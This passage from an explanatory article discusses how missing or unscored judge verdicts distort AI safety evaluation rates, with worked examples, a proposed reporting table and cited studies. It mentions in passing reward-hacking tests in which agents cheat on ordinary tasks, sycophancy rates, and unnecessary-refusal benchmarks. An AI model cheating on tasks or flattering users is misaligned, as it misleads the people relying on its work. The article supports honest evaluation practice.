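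Their outcome is a continuous score, so the odds-ratio result doesn't apply directly, but its warning is still relevant. When evaluators compare models, the "treatment" is the choice of model, so they need to know whether the judge rates harmful text from each model differently. It might if one model's harmful responses are explicit instructions and the other's are only suggestive. Evaluators can check by running the judge on known harmful and safe responses from both models.

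### Comparing only the prompts scored for both models

Evaluators often restrict a comparison to the prompts for which both models have a verdict, which here leaves 9,000 prompts. Suppose Model B gave 80 harmful responses to low-risk prompts and 220 to high-risk ones, spread evenly within each category. The 9,000 prompts would then include 78 of the low-risk harmful responses and 132 of the high-risk ones. That total of 210 gives Model B a rate of 2.3%, while Model A's rate is still 2.0%.

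The restriction shrinks the apparent difference from 1.0 to 0.3 points because both models now have the same number and mix of prompts, but the models are still ranked in the wrong order. The 1,000 dropped prompts account for 200 of Model A's harmful responses and only 90 of Model B's, because how the judge handled Model A's responses determined which prompts were dropped.

This bias disappears if only the prompt determines whether the judge gives a verdict, as in the Manacá evaluation, but the comparison then probably leaves out the most dangerous prompts.

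Model B gave harmful responses to 9% of the dropped prompts and 2.3% of the remaining ones, so the dropped prompts are riskier. In this example, prompt category explains the whole difference. If Model B also did worse on the dropped high-risk prompts than on the remaining high-risk ones, evaluators would have reason to look for another feature that makes prompts riskier and harder to score.

### How a change of judge creates a false trend

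Developers who track harm across releases can mistake a change in coverage for a change in the model. Suppose a developer publishes complete-case rates for three releases, each with 10,000 responses, and changes to a more reliable judge each time:

| Release | Harmful | Unscored | Harmful among unscored | True rate | Complete-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 380 | 1,000 | 200 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
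| Second | 340 | 500 | 100 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Third | 300 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The model's harm rate falls by about a fifth while the published rate rises by half. Switching to a judge that declines to annotate more of the harmful text would have the opposite effect and could make a model seem safer when it isn't.

If the developer saved the old responses, the new judge can score a random sample of them, including some that the old judge left unscored. A harm rate of about 3.8% for the first release would show that the model had improved. Running both judges on the same responses also shows whether they apply the same standard of harm, since their standards can differ even when both score every response.

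The rest of the test environment can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the infrastructure set-up alone can change scores on coding benchmarks by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Those benchmarks measure capability, but safety tests of agents could plausibly have the same problem. If an agent runs out of memory or time before it can do anything harmful, evaluators may drop the run or count it as safe.

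### Missing results in composite scores

Sometimes a model has no result on one of several benchmarks. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model to refuse requests for political persuasion. They tested the models on three general sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They used one judge to measure how many responses were unsafe and another, WildGuard, to measure how many were refusals. When they audited their files, they found that 112 refusal-score files were missing for WildJailbreak and 109 for each of the other two benchmarks.

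Their script averages whichever scores are present, so the same column can contain averages over different benchmarks. This can change the results a lot because some benchmarks are much harder than others. The paper quotes unsafe-response rates for an earlier training method, ThinkSafe, of 9.14% on HarmBench, 0.32% on StrongREJECT and 7.35% on WildJailbreak, which average 5.6%. The script would give 8.2% if the StrongREJECT score were missing and 3.8% if the HarmBench score were missing. A model with rates of 10%, 0.5% and 8% is worse on all three, but without its HarmBench score it would average 4.3% and look safer than ThinkSafe at 5.6%.

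López-Ávila and colleagues sensibly base their main comparisons on the average of unsafe responses, and show results that depend on the refusal average only where all the required scores exist. They also say that figures should compare models with the same set of benchmarks. Their wording suggests that they hadn't finished computing the refusal scores, which would be less worrying than a judge declining to score the worst responses.

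Refusal verdicts can also be missing from the evaluation. If WildGuard's output lacks the expected phrase, the software records "not a refusal" and doesn't log the failure. This default makes a model look less safe on harmful prompts and better on harmless ones, where the researchers measure unnecessary refusals. Such failures are probably rare. The researchers did log parse failures when they built one set of training data with the same judge, and they found one among the 8,009 prompts they dropped.

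Developers can also leave results unpublished. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) listed which of 24 prominent models had public results on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 had complete results, 9 had results only for an earlier version of the model, and 94 had no public results. Thirteen models had no results on any benchmark, and no model had results on all five. Only three models, all Anthropic's, had results on Anthropic's red-teaming benchmark.

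An average of the published results would have been close to meaningless. Developers can also choose which scores to publish after seeing them, so the unpublished scores may be worse. Kaiyom and colleagues solved both problems by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models themselves.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has more results but still has gaps. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 on reward hacking, or how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker lists 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

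The tracker's front page shows each result separately, which prevents the worst mistakes. It lists Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% on chemical misuse, 6.2% on biological misuse and 8.0% on reward hacking. It lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6% on reward hacking, 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. The averages are 6.6% and 22.1%, a difference of about 15 points, but the models can fairly be compared only on reward hacking, the one test in both lists, where the difference is about 11 points.

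A single missing run can matter when the rates are this low. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test that has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The published score is the mean over scenarios. If a scenario has only one variant, one cheating run out of five adds 20% / 25 = 0.8 percentage points to that mean. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 1.1%, so one missing run could in principle change their order, though it couldn't close the gap with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

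### What a report should contain

A published rate is much more useful with the counts behind it. For the worked example, a full report could fit in one table. (The reasons for loss come from the invented breakdown used earlier.)

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Scored outputs | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful, low-risk prompts | 78 of 7,800 scored | 80 of 8,000 scored |
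| Harmful, high-risk prompts | 102 of 1,200 scored | 220 of 2,000 scored |
| Coverage, low-risk prompts | 97.5% | 100% |
| Coverage, high-risk prompts | 60.0% | 100% |
| Reasons for loss | 660 judge refusals or blocked calls, 240 unreadable replies, 100 in a lost file | None |
| Bounds | 1.8% to 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Follow-up sample | 100 drawn at random, all scored, 20 harmful | Not needed |
| Rule for the headline rate | Follow-up estimate | All outputs scored |
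| Headline rate | 3.8% (95% range 3.1% to 4.5%) | 3.0% |

Most of this takes no extra work if the evaluators have kept a complete log. A reader can calculate the complete-case rate, the fail-open and fail-closed rates, and the bounds from just the planned, scored and harmful counts. The MAR estimate also requires the counts by prompt category. Only the follow-up result needs new verdicts. If a report gives only "2.0% (n = 9,000)", readers can work out that 180 responses were harmful, but not that another 1,000 are missing.

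Evaluators should also report their rule for unscored outputs, and they should choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer who wanted Model A to look safer could choose any of the first three rules in the comparison at the start of this section.

Readers often can't assume they know how a study handled missing data. Lin and Liu reviewed 158 articles from two leading political science journals and found that about half state or imply that the researchers dropped incomplete cases, while only 11 describe a model for filling in the missing values. They also note that several standard regression functions in the statistical software R drop incomplete cases by default, so researchers can exclude these cases without choosing to.

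Even one missing response can lead to a dispute. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR called it a "significant issue" that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative in its summary of a staff survey. It also recommended a larger sample, which would make any single response matter less.

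Papers should also define the number of scored outputs, counting only those for which the judge gave a verdict. López-Ávila and colleagues list the planned and scored items for every benchmark, which many papers don't do. For WildJailbreak, both numbers are 2,000. But unreadable refusal verdicts get a default value, so the refusal scores would show full coverage even if the judge had failed on some items.

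Their table also shows why a report should separate missing scores from deliberate exclusions. It lists 450 prompts for XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, but only 250 were scored. The other 200 were deliberately left out because they are unsafe and the measure covers only safe prompts.

Published recommendations support several of these items. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless, and that benchmarks typically report this share without a confidence interval. It recommends stating which risks a benchmark covers and which it excludes. Reporting coverage by group does the same for a single run, because a topic on which the judge gave no verdicts is in effect a risk that the evaluation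 excluded.

Yu and colleagues also recommend calling such a figure an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of a probability. When annotations are missing, the report also needs to state the denominator, because Model A's observed frequency of harm is 2.0% of its scored responses but 1.8% of all its responses.
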